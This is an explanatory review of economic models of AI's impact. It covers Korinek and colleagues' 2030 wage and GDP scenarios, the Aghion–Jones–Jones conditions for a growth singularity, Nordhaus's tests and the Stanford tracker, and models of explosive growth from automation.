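The wage can change sign because workers and owners of capital split a fixed gain. In a competitive economy, the income of workers and capital owners adds up to output, so to a first approximation

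wage growth = (share of work done with AI × log gain per instance) − ⅔ × growth of capital's rental price,

where ⅔ is the capital share divided by the labour share, and growth means the change relative to the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario the first term is 12% × 0.45 = 5.4 percent. If capital were in unlimited supply, its price would not change and workers would get the whole gain. At ε = 3 the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, and the wage gain shrinks to about 2 percent.

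The rental price of capital rises because automating a task moves its whole wage bill to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. If the saving is small and new machines are slow to arrive, capital becomes so expensive that workers lose more than the saving is worth. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues give an example that combines the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's level of displacement and ε = 1. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of that gain.

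The effect on the average wage changes sign at an ε of roughly 1.5 in the substantial scenario and 1.7 in the extreme one, based on interpolation between the published runs. The main value of 3 is above both, but the evidence for it is thin. Korinek and colleagues took an estimate of about 6 for the very long run and halved it, because the economy needs decades to adjust fully. They say that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but argue that much of the new capital will be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

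That argument is plausible for chips and servers, but less so for the electricity they use. *The Economics of Transformative AI* distinguishes inputs that can be reproduced, such as computers and robots, from those that cannot, such as land, raw materials and perhaps energy. Korinek and colleagues' model has a single capital good, so it could represent an electricity shortage only as a lower ε.

The value of ε therefore reflects a structural assumption. An infinite ε describes a small economy that can borrow freely from the rest of the world, where better technology cannot lower the average wage. At ε = 0, the capital stock doesn't respond to AI. Economists who disagree about ε may in fact disagree about whether the economy is open, how long adjustment takes, or what counts as capital.

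The supply equation also leaves out people's decisions about saving. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so fast growth normally pushes up the return that savers demand. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that adding this link could raise the return to capital substantially, and plan to include it in a later version. That could erase the wage gain in the extreme scenario, where GDP grows by 15 percent a year. The gain disappears once the net return reaches about 9.2 percent, less than one percentage point above its level in the main run.

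Korinek's earlier paper with Donghyun Suh also left the direction of wages open. In the paper, wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

### Changing σ as well

Korinek and colleagues never vary σ, although they note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They also leave the initial labour share and the parameters for ideas unchanged, and they don't test the job-search parameters separately from the scenarios.

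The effect of σ is easy to check, because the paper gives an exact solution for a simpler economy in which workers move freely between occupations and everyone who wants a job has one. The next table applies that solution to the extreme scenario's AI inputs. Each cell shows the change in GDP, then the change in the average wage.

| σ | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +31%, −23.2% | +41%, +4.9% | +48%, +25.9% |
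| 0.5 | +29%, −14.0% | +43%, +6.5% | +58%, +29.4% |
| 0.9 | +29%, −6.7% | +48%, +8.8% | +82%, +36.6% |
| 1.5 | +33%, −0.7% | +60%, +12.2% | +160%, +55.5% |

At σ = 0.5 and ε = 3, GDP rises by 43 percent here and by 32 percent in the full model. The results differ mainly because the full model includes unemployment. In every row, the average wage falls at ε = 1 and rises at ε = 3, so for these inputs its direction depends much more on the supply of capital than on σ. The labour share is below 52 percent in every cell.

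The GDP gain depends on how σ and ε interact. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.5 barely changes GDP when capital is scarce, but more than triples the gain when capital is unlimited. The published range of 21 to 43 percent therefore understates the uncertainty about GDP, because it comes from varying only ε, with σ fixed at 0.5.

Fixing σ below 1 also builds in one of the paper's main results, that cognitive employment shrinks in every scenario. In the model, a worker with AI needs less time for each instance, and when σ is below 1, cheaper work does not attract enough extra demand to make up for the time saved. Automation then removes more jobs. Ignoring second-order terms, cognitive employment can grow only if

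(σ − 1) × share of AI use that assists × log gain > share that replaces × (1 − new tasks per automated task).

The left side is negative whenever σ is below 1. If σ were 2, AI replaced workers in only a fifth of its uses, and the other inputs came from the modest scenario, the left side would be 0.24 and the right side 0.10, so cognitive employment would rise. Anthropic reports that some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. None of the three published scenarios could have supported that doubt, because they all use σ = 0.5.

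### Lower pay or lost jobs

The other parameter Korinek and colleagues tested is wage rigidity, the share of the gap between the cognitive wage and its market-clearing level that remains after a year. At 0 the wage adjusts at once, at 0.5 half the gap closes in a year, and at 0.9 half the gap takes nearly seven years to close.

| Scenario | Rigidity | GDP | Average wage | Cognitive wage | Other wage | Cognitive employment | Cognitive unemployment | All unemployment |
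|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 0.5 | +8.3% | +2.1% | −0.3% | +5.9% | −3.9% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| | 0.75 | +7.9% | +2.2% | +0.7% | +4.5% | −4.6% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| | 0.9 | +7.7% | +2.3% | +1.4% | +3.7% | −5.0% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Extreme | 0 | +36.6% | +1.6% | −42.2% | +70.1% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| | 0.5 | +32.4% | +9.7% | −11.5% | +33.6% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| | 0.75 | +30.5% | +11.1% | −2.9% | +25.8% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
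| | 0.9 | +29.2% | +11.9% | +2.8% | +21.1% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Wage rigidity hardly affects GDP, but it determines whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages are flexible, nearly all of these workers keep working but their pay falls by 42 percent. If wages are very rigid, their pay rises slightly and 24 percent are unemployed.

The group's total pay, which is its wage multiplied by its employment, falls by about 43 percent when wages are flexible and by just over a quarter when they are most rigid. This loss varies less than the fall in either the wage or employment. The average wage is misleading because it covers only people with jobs, and it rises most in the run with the highest unemployment.

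Korinek and colleagues say economists have not agreed on a value for this parameter. People who keep their jobs rarely take pay cuts, which suggests a value of about 0.9, but pay for new hires adjusts quickly. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect wages to become more flexible after a large, visible and permanent shock.

### What the equations leave out

Research contributes almost nothing to these results. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is 0.6 percent above its no-AI path and is growing by 2.0 percent a year instead of 1.7. The effect is small mostly because of the model's structure. Research gets a fixed share of GDP, so a 32 percent rise in GDP gives it 32 percent more resources, and the growth rate of ideas can rise by at most the same proportion. Even with no diminishing returns to research (β = 0 instead of the paper's 2.86), the stock of ideas would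 grow by only about 2.2 percent a year.

In the model, new ideas also don't improve AI or automate more tasks, so it cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues call its innovation effect "likely a lower bound". Any gains from AI improving itself have to be included in the assumed productivity gain per instance. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI, which the model's equations don't include. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress. Korinek has also worked with Tom Davidson and others on a model in which automated research can produce explosive growth.

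The model also excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the extreme scenario, wages rise 34 percent for electricians, builders and other workers outside the cognitive group, but this gain depends on AI raising demand for physical work without being able to do any of it.

The positive effect on GDP also follows partly from the model's assumptions. AI never makes a task more expensive, and the economy can always sell what it produces. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. In their runs, GDP rises under a range of assumptions about capital supply and wage rigidity, but they do not test whether a collapse in demand could reverse the gain.

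### Can measurement settle the disagreement?

Korinek and colleagues hope that economists can restate their disagreements as different values for a few measurable parameters. They tried this with the public in an August 2026 survey of 10,980 US adults. They asked what AI will be able to do by 2030, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will replace or assist workers, and how long displaced workers will take to find jobs. They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question.

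The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of respondents fell between 3 and 19 percent. The median respondent expected AI to affect more tasks than in the substantial scenario, but to replace workers in only about half of its uses, as in the modest one. Restating opinions as parameters shows where people disagree. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent said it cuts the time at least in half.

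Measuring the parameters is harder. When cognitive workers judged a list of eight tasks, their median answers implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When they were asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. Using the lower figure would reduce the share of tasks AI affects from 44 to 17 percent, which is below the share in the modest scenario. The productivity gain is just as uncertain. Trials and data from leading firms suggest 0.30 to 0.45 in logs, but an estimate based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models gives 1.6, or a fivefold speed-up.

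Some of this uncertainty should shrink soon. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek said the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising, though the article adds that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. The scenarios' growth curves imply that AI was involved in 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026 and will be involved in about 2, 4 or 7 percent by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario. Distinguishing the scenarios requires measuring the share of work that involves AI to within a couple of percentage points. Surveys of firms cannot measure this share directly, because a firm that uses AI may use it for very few tasks.

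Better data on AI use would narrow the range for GDP more than the range for wages. The wage results also depend on the supply of capital, the rigidity of wages and how quickly large numbers of workers change jobs in response to a shock the economy hasn't yet had. An economist could know exactly how much work AI does in 2028 and still not know whether the average wage will be above or below its no-AI path in 2030. Better data on AI use also wouldn't settle structural disagreements. For example, someone who expects AI to speed up research directly has no parameter to change, and can only raise the assumed gains by hand.

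### Trusting directions and discounting sizes

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulates 2,000 households in an economy where every payment is someone else's receipt, to find which taxes can reach the profits of a foreign company that owns the AI. He trusts the conclusions that depend only on whether a mechanism exists and in which direction it works. He treats every number as illustrative, and lists demand, politics and the pace of AI progress as outside the model.

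The ranking of taxes is one of the more reliable results. In the main run, the owner's profit from its AI models is about 13 percent of national output. A 10 percent levy on AI revenue raises 3.7 percent of output, while a 15 percent tax on robots raises only 1.5 percent, because the lasting profit comes from the AI models and not the machines. The levy still raises more when the owner's profit margin varies from 10 to 40 percent of the value that AI and cognitive workers produce. The unemployment estimate is much less reliable. It changes by more than 20 percentage points depending on how much displacement turns into joblessness, the parameter with the least evidence behind it.

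The paper also varies eight parameters together and calculates a Sobol index for each, which is roughly the share of a result's variation that the parameter causes, alone or in combination with others. For the government's net wealth, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital tasks has an index of about 1.0 and the other parameters have indices near zero. The main runs fix that elasticity at 0.6. Korinek and colleagues published no comparable analysis, so readers cannot see how much each input contributes to the range of results.

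Some of the conclusions Wossnig trusts are less general than they sound. One is that an untaxed foreign owner gradually acquires the country's capital. The direction of this result is robust only because it assumes that the owner reinvests its AI profits. In the main run, the owner ends up with about 70 percent of the capital. If it takes its profits home as goods instead, its share falls to zero, and the country loses about a quarter of its output because less is invested there.

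Whether the average wage rises or falls in Korinek and colleagues' model depends on the size of a parameter, so this result does not fit Wossnig's division. Cheaper production raises the wage and scarcer capital lowers it, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The ranking of taxes is more robust because it depends on which income each tax can reach, not on the size of that income.

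## When automation makes growth explode: the Aghion–Jones–Jones model

The 2030 scenarios give research a fixed share of GDP, which keeps the feedback from AI to discovery small. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) let machines take over tasks in research as well as in goods production. More capital then produces more ideas, which produce more capital. Whether this loop ends in a singularity depends on how many tasks machines do, how fast ideas get harder to find (measured by β), and how tasks combine in the production function. A singularity can occur while people still do some of the work if the function is Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1), but if tasks are complements (σ below 1), it cannot occur as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks in both sectors.

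### The Cobb–Douglas version

The model has one equation for goods and one for the growth rate of knowledge:

Y = A^η × K^(f_Y) × L^(1 − f_Y)

g = θ × K^(f_A) × S^(1 − f_A) × A^(−β)

Here S is the number of researchers, L is the number of other workers, and η is the percentage by which output rises when knowledge A rises by 1 percent. The automated shares appear as exponents, an idea from Joseph Zeira's 1998 model. Each task has its own small exponent, which moves from labour to capital when a machine takes over the task. In a competitive economy f_Y is therefore also capital's share of income, which is about 40 percent today in Korinek and colleagues' calibration.

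The goods equation cannot make growth explode by itself. If knowledge grows at a constant rate g, output per worker grows at ηg/(1 − f_Y). With η = 1 and knowledge growing by 1.2 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year when f_Y is 40 percent and by 4 percent a year when it is 70 percent. Automation raises growth because better technology leads to more saving and more machines, but growth settles at a new constant rate.

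The research equation adds the missing feedback. Trammell and Korinek give a short derivation of what follows. If the capital stock stays proportional to output, then K ∝ A^η × K^(f_Y), which rearranges to

K ∝ A^(η/(1 − f_Y)).

Putting this into the research equation, with the number of researchers constant, gives

g ∝ A^(ηf_A/(1 − f_Y) − β).

If the exponent is positive, knowledge grows faster the more of it there is, and it becomes infinite at a finite date. Dividing by β turns this into the singularity condition:

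(η/(1 − f_Y)) × (f_A/β) > 1.

The left side is the gain of the loop. A 1 percent rise in knowledge eventually raises the capital stock by η/(1 − f_Y) percent, and each extra percent of capital allows knowledge to rise by f_A/β percent before discovery slows to its earlier pace. If the product of these two ratios is above 1, each round of the loop raises knowledge by a larger percentage than the round before.

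This derivation is not quite a proof, because capital falls behind output when growth speeds up. The 2019 chapter included a proof, but Trammell found an error in it and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones suspected there was a simpler proof and gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. The resulting proof, published in Jones (2026), *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, replaces capital with k = K^(1 − f_Y) and knowledge with a = A^β. Leaving depreciation aside, k then rises at a speed proportional to a^(η/β), and a rises at a speed proportional to k^(f_A/(1 − f_Y)). The speed of each variable depends only on the other, and the product of the two exponents is the loop gain. If the gain is above 1, the speed of a eventually grows more than proportionally with a, which is enough for a to reach infinity in finite time. Depreciation cannot prevent this, because it grows only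 in proportion to k. The 2019 condition is therefore correct, despite the error in its original proof.

### How much automation the condition requires

Suppose η = 1 and β = 3.1, which fits Bloom and colleagues' estimate that λ/β is about one third if λ is 1. Even if machines do all research (f_A = 1), the condition requires 1/(1 − f_Y) to exceed 3.1, so machines must also do more than about 68 percent of goods tasks. This share is measured by value, so a task that earns twice as much counts twice as much.

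The next table shows how the threshold for f_Y changes with the automation of research and with β.

| Research tasks automated | β = 1 | β = 1.67 | β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 68% |
| 75% | 25% | 55% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% | 92% |
| 10% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

The middle column uses λ/β = 3/5, an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that Trammell and Korinek report. Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as research has expanded, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Automated research would avoid this decline in ability because a developer can run many copies of its best AI system. At their value, the threshold with fully automated research is 40 percent, about equal to capital's share today, so automating research alone would bring the economy to the edge of a singularity. At β = 3.1, it would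 bring the loop gain only to 0.54.

Crossing the threshold does not determine how soon the singularity arrives. If research is fully automated, β is 3.1, and knowledge starts out growing by 1 percent a year, the singularity is at least 430 years away when machines do 70 percent of goods tasks, and at least 53 years away when they do 80 percent. Both figures assume that capital keeps pace with output. It would not, so the true delays are longer. A parameter change too small to measure can move the economy across the threshold, but only a larger change would matter within a lifetime.

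The condition also assumes that all research is one activity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the condition to several research sectors, where advances in one sector help research in the others.

### The knife-edge

With constant numbers of workers and researchers, steady exponential growth requires the loop gain to equal exactly 1. A gain above 1 leads to a singularity, while a gain below 1 means that knowledge keeps increasing but its growth rate falls towards zero. Nothing in the model pushes the gain towards 1, and even if it equaled 1, automating another task would change it. Economists call this a knife-edge requirement, and they distrust models that need one to explain the fairly steady growth of the past century.

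Population growth removes the problem below the threshold. If workers and researchers both increase at rate n, knowledge grows in the long run at

(n/β)/(1 − loop gain).

With n = 1 percent and β = 3.1, long-run growth is 0.3 percent a year when the gain is zero, 0.6 percent at a gain of 0.5, 3.2 percent at 0.9 and 32 percent at 0.99. It rises continuously towards infinity as the gain approaches 1, so explosive growth (30 percent a year) can begin just below the singularity threshold.

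An economy close to the knife-edge also takes a long time to move away from steady growth. Take a constant population again, with knowledge growing by 2 percent a year and β = 3.1. At a gain of 1.01, the singularity arrives after about 1,600 years. At 0.99, the economy eventually stagnates, but its growth rate takes about 1,600 years to halve. Over the first century, the two economies would show nearly identical steady growth.

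### What complementary tasks change

The Cobb–Douglas version also implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over work, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. This mismatch is why Aghion and colleagues prefer a version with complementary tasks, where the work left to people limits output.

At σ = 0.5, a fixed workforce limits output to 1/(1 − f_Y)² times its unautomated level, and a similar limit applies to research. If machines do nine tenths of research tasks, effective research effort can rise at most 100-fold, however many computers are available. With β = 3.1, a 100-fold rise eventually makes the stock of knowledge 4.4 times larger than it would have been, and the growth rate then returns to its old path. If β were zero, the same automation would raise the growth rate permanently.

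Under Cobb–Douglas, with 90 percent of tasks automated in both sectors, η = 1 and β = 3.1, the loop gain is 10 × 0.29 = 2.9, which means a singularity. With the same automated shares but σ = 0.5, growth is limited by people.

The reason is that the exponents in the singularity condition are really capital's shares of spending in goods and research. A Cobb–Douglas function fixes them. With complements they fall as machines become plentiful, because

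capital share/labour share = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(−(1 − σ)/σ).

Growth can still accelerate for a while. Suppose machines do 90 percent of tasks in both sectors, and capital per worker is at the lowest level at which firms use machines for everything they can do. Capital's share is then 90 percent and the loop gain is 2.9. As capital accumulates, its share falls, and the gain drops below 1 once the share is under 76 percent. At σ = 0.5 this happens when capital per worker has roughly tripled. At σ = 0.9 capital per worker must first grow about 15,000-fold. (Both figures assume that capital per person is the same in the two sectors and that capital keeps pace with output.)

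Any fixed σ below 1 therefore rules out a singularity as long as people keep a fixed share of the tasks in each sector, but the size of σ determines whether growth reaches its limit early or after an enormous boom. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek argue that natural resources could eventually halt growth but would not slow it until their share of income had risen substantially. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calibrate a weak-link model to find how strongly such limits constrain growth.

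### Constant shares with continuing automation

When tasks are complements, the capital share can also stay constant as automation continues. Automation raises the share by giving machines more tasks, while capital accumulation lowers it, and these two effects can offset each other.

In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100 percent without reaching it. Output growth settles at 2 percent a year and capital's share of income at about one third. Workers keep the other two thirds while doing a shrinking range of tasks, because the price of those tasks keeps rising relative to everything else.

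At σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as making workers 2 percent more productive. If people save a quarter of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, capital's share ends up at (2% + 5%)/25% = 28 percent. If firms in this example automate more than 10 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the stock of machines cannot grow fast enough to keep up, capital's share goes to 100 percent, and output grows by about 20 percent a year. The economy then behaves as if it were fully automated, even though there are still tasks that people can do and machines cannot.

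Gradually automating research works like a growing number of researchers, because the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.5, β = 3.1 and no population growth, if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year in both goods and research, knowledge grows by about 0.65 percent a year and output by about 2.65 percent. This steady growth doesn't depend on the Cobb–Douglas knife-edge, but it does require automation to follow a particular path, and nothing in the model implies that it would.

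A constant capital share doesn't guarantee constant growth either. All the progress in the first simulation comes from automation, but machines also improve at tasks they already do. When Aghion and colleagues add general productivity growth of 2 percent a year and choose the pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant, output growth speeds up. In that case

output growth = productivity growth + f_Y × capital growth.

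If capital grows about as fast as output, productivity growth of 1 percent gives output growth of 2 percent when half of all tasks are automated and 10 percent when nine tenths are. Aghion and colleagues call the required pace of automation a knife-edge. They get closer to US data by alternating 30-year periods with and without new automation, which can produce a high capital share together with slow growth. This shows that the model can fit the data, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because different timings of automation can produce a wide range of outcomes.

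### When no task needs a person

If machines do every task in goods production, output is proportional to capital and the human bottleneck disappears at any σ. The growth rate is then productivity growth plus saving per machine minus depreciation. Suppose each machine yields 0.3 units of output a year, people save a quarter of output, 5 percent of machines wear out each year, and productivity rises by 1 percent a year. Output at first grows by 3.5 percent a year. After 70 years each machine yields twice as much and growth is 11 percent, and after about 150 years growth passes 30 percent. The growth rate rises forever but is finite at every date. If research also uses capital without a human bottleneck, the model has a singularity whatever the value of β.

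Fully automating research alone has a weaker effect. If goods production still depends on people, capital grows only in line with knowledge, so a singularity requires β to be below η. This condition fails at β = 3 and η = 1. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with these values, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Discovery would also speed up temporarily as capital moved into research.

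The next table collects the cases. It assumes constant numbers of workers and researchers, and β above η.

| How tasks combine | What machines do | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Loop gain below 1 | Slows towards zero |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Loop gain exactly 1 | Steady and exponential |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Loop gain above 1 | Singularity |
| Complements (σ < 1) | A fixed share below 100% in both sectors | Slows towards zero |
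| Complements (σ < 1) | A constant fraction of remaining tasks each year in both sectors | Steady, unless automation outruns capital |
| Complements (σ < 1) | All research, a fixed share of goods tasks | Slows towards zero after a burst |
| Complements (σ < 1) | All goods tasks, a fixed share of research | Accelerates, no singularity |
| Complements (σ < 1) | All tasks in both sectors | Singularity |
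| Substitutes (σ > 1) | Any fixed share above zero in both sectors | Explosive under fairly general conditions |

The step from almost full to full automation changes the growth regime, but it matters less for the size of the economy over a few decades. At σ = 0.5, workers who still do one task in a thousand can support a million times the output they would produce without automation. Doubt that machines will ever do the last task is therefore a good argument against a singularity, but growth could still be very fast.

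### Limits other than human labour

Aghion and colleagues also consider limits that could remain under full automation, including the difficulty of finding new ideas. If human researchers struggle because they have too much to learn before they reach the frontier, an AI that can absorb far more knowledge may face a lower β. But if good ideas are running out, AI has the same problem. The estimate of β from human research mixes the two causes, so it may be too high for AI.

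Essential tasks that are hard to improve also limit growth. Power plants, for example, have become only modestly more efficient and face a thermodynamic ceiling. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking. Aghion and colleagues show that self-improving AI could become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks while output stays finite, because physical tasks limit output. The result changes if superintelligence also finds ways to improve physical work without limit.

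AI could also slow growth by weakening the incentive to innovate. An innovator earns profits until a better product appears. If AI speeds up one stage of research but another stage still needs people, new products arrive sooner, profits end sooner, and companies have less reason to pay for the human stage. Aghion and colleagues construct an example in which growth falls as a result. Their main equations leave out this effect because research in them depends on resources, not profit.

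### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to determine from data whether a singularity is approaching. His model has no research equation. Growth explodes because "information capital", such as computers and software, substitutes for labour. In his main example, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then takes off after about 70 years. Wages also take off, growing by 200 percent a year by year 80, even though nearly all income goes to capital. Output is finite at every date, so growth accelerates without reaching a singularity in the mathematical sense. To date a singularity, Nordhaus defines it as growth above 20 percent a year.

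He derived six signs that should appear in US data if the economy were on such a path. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a revised set of indicators each month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, launched in June 2026. The table compares his results with the tracker's reading of July 1, 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
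| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped because the ratio could move either way |
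| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but slow | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| Hidden gains from computing that raise productivity in other industries | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share passes 80 percent. At the recent pace, capital's share would pass that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. He therefore concluded that the singularity was not near.

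He also tested whether consumers are shifting their spending towards fast-improving products, which would raise growth without causing a singularity. In data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The test of substitution is the most important and the least conclusive, because the estimates don't establish whether the elasticity is above or below 1. They also describe past machines, and AI may make capital a better substitute for labour. Trammell and Korinek read the later literature as showing that capital and labour are still complements. In 2025 they reported that updating Nordhaus's analysis did not change his conclusions, and that the supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign of machines building machines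 without people.

The 2026 readings are slightly more suggestive of a transformation, though the Lab sees no decisive evidence of one. Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. Real interest rates moved from neutral to mild between the June and July readings, and electricity generation is also mild. The most direct measures, growth in output, labour productivity and TFP, show no break from the past.

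The Lab's method can give a strong rating to a series that merely continues an old upward trend. The Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, then estimates how unusual recent values would be if the trend had gone flat in 2010. Values in the top 5 percent count as strong evidence and those in the next 15 percent as mild. Both strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and R&D in business assets, are continuing old upward trends. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 of the 12 would rate mild or strong by chance. Six did, but several of them measure overlapping things.

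Demand for computing also bears on this question. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) noted that as computing prices fell over several decades, demand rose about enough to keep computing's share of the economy broadly constant. AI could take over the economy if demand now responds more strongly to falling prices. If it responds less, a few fields such as coding and mathematics will change radically while others change little. Quiggin finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says no one can tell.

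The tests are better at detecting some kinds of growth explosion than others. In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates over decades while income shifts towards capital, so data that show neither change are evidence against it. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, output growth speeds up while capital's share of income stays constant, so a rising capital share, one of Nordhaus's two positive signs, would never appear. Trammell and Korinek argue that if AI automates research before production, the economic data might give almost no warning.

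## Why many growth models agree on explosive growth, and what they all assume

Because economic data might give so little warning, the case for an AI growth explosion rests mainly on theory, especially the agreement between models. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argued that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu claimed the same in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, for models with different returns to scale and different sources of technical progress. Trammell and Korinek, in a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, call the effect of fully automating production robust. The models agree mostly because they all assume that AI can do nearly all the work people do and that investment can multiply the supply of AI.

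### What each review varied

In his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Most models that economists use for such long-range forecasts treat labour and technology as exogenous, so saving alone cannot sustain growth in them. Davidson found that if capital can substitute very effectively for labour, models designed to explain the steady growth of the past century typically predict explosive growth instead. Models with an idea production function add the feedback from output to research. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible because ideas are getting harder to find and population growth is slowing.

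Erdil and Besiroglu set out two models that differ in their returns to scale. The first is

Y = A × K^κ,

where K includes AI workers as well as machines and buildings. Knowledge A follows an idea production function, with research effort paid for out of output. The exponent κ is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent. The model has a singularity if

κ + λ/β > 1.

Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at 0.32, so κ must exceed 0.68 for growth to be explosive. If AI replaced labour completely and no other input were scarce, κ would be 1. A land share of 5 percent would lower κ to 0.95, and λ/β would then need to exceed only 0.05, less than a sixth of the estimate. Given full automation, growth would therefore still be explosive even if the true values of λ/β and the land share were quite different from these.

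The second model has constant returns to scale and no technical progress. Workers, human or digital, have a Cobb–Douglas share of 0.7, and other capital has the remaining 0.3. People invest a fraction s of output in AI workers and other capital, and each AI worker costs c dollars to build. Leaving depreciation aside, Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold implies a long-run annual growth rate of

30% × s × (150,000/c)^0.7.

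They estimate c from the human brain, which performs roughly 3 × 10²² operations a year. A dollar of hardware performed about 2 × 10¹⁸ a year, so an AI as efficient as the brain would need $15,000 of hardware. At that cost, growth reaches 30 percent when people save about a fifth of output. The next table applies the formula to other values.

| Cost of an AI worker | Saving 10% | Saving 20% | Saving 30% |
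|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 32% | 65% | 97% |
| $15,000 | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| $50,000 | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| $150,000 | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The $15,000 covers only computing, but many jobs also require a physical body. If AI workers and other capital lose 10 percent of their value each year, every figure in the table falls by 10 percentage points. At a saving rate of 20 percent, an AI worker that costs $50,000 would then give growth of about 3 percent, which is close to normal.

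Erdil and Besiroglu also let investment take effect gradually, as a weighted average of past spending, and found only a minor reduction in growth. With an average lag of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies g × (1 + gτ) = the rate without a lag. A two-year lag reduces growth from 30 to 21 percent, and a five-year lag to 16 percent. Both rates are far above today's, but neither meets their definition of explosive growth, which requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent.

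The two models also differ in that growth keeps accelerating in the first but is constant in the second, where it counts as explosive only if AI workers are cheap enough to push it above 30 percent. Davidson's claims about "explosive growth" and those of Erdil and Besiroglu cover both results, so the models agree less than the shared phrase suggests.

The reviews do not treat the models as forecasts. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

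### Production, research and wages

Trammell and Korinek rank the main conclusions by how much they depend on further assumptions. The conclusion that depends on them least is that fully automating production raises growth dramatically and pushes the labour share towards zero, which holds in nearly every version they consider. Automating research alone may not be enough to raise growth dramatically, and wages can rise or fall.

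The first result holds even if people save less as they grow richer. In the standard model of saving, consumption grows at a rate of

(r − ρ)/γ,

where r is the return on capital, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how strongly people want to keep consumption even over time. When machines do all the work and keep improving, r rises without limit. Growth does too, unless γ also rises without limit as people get richer.

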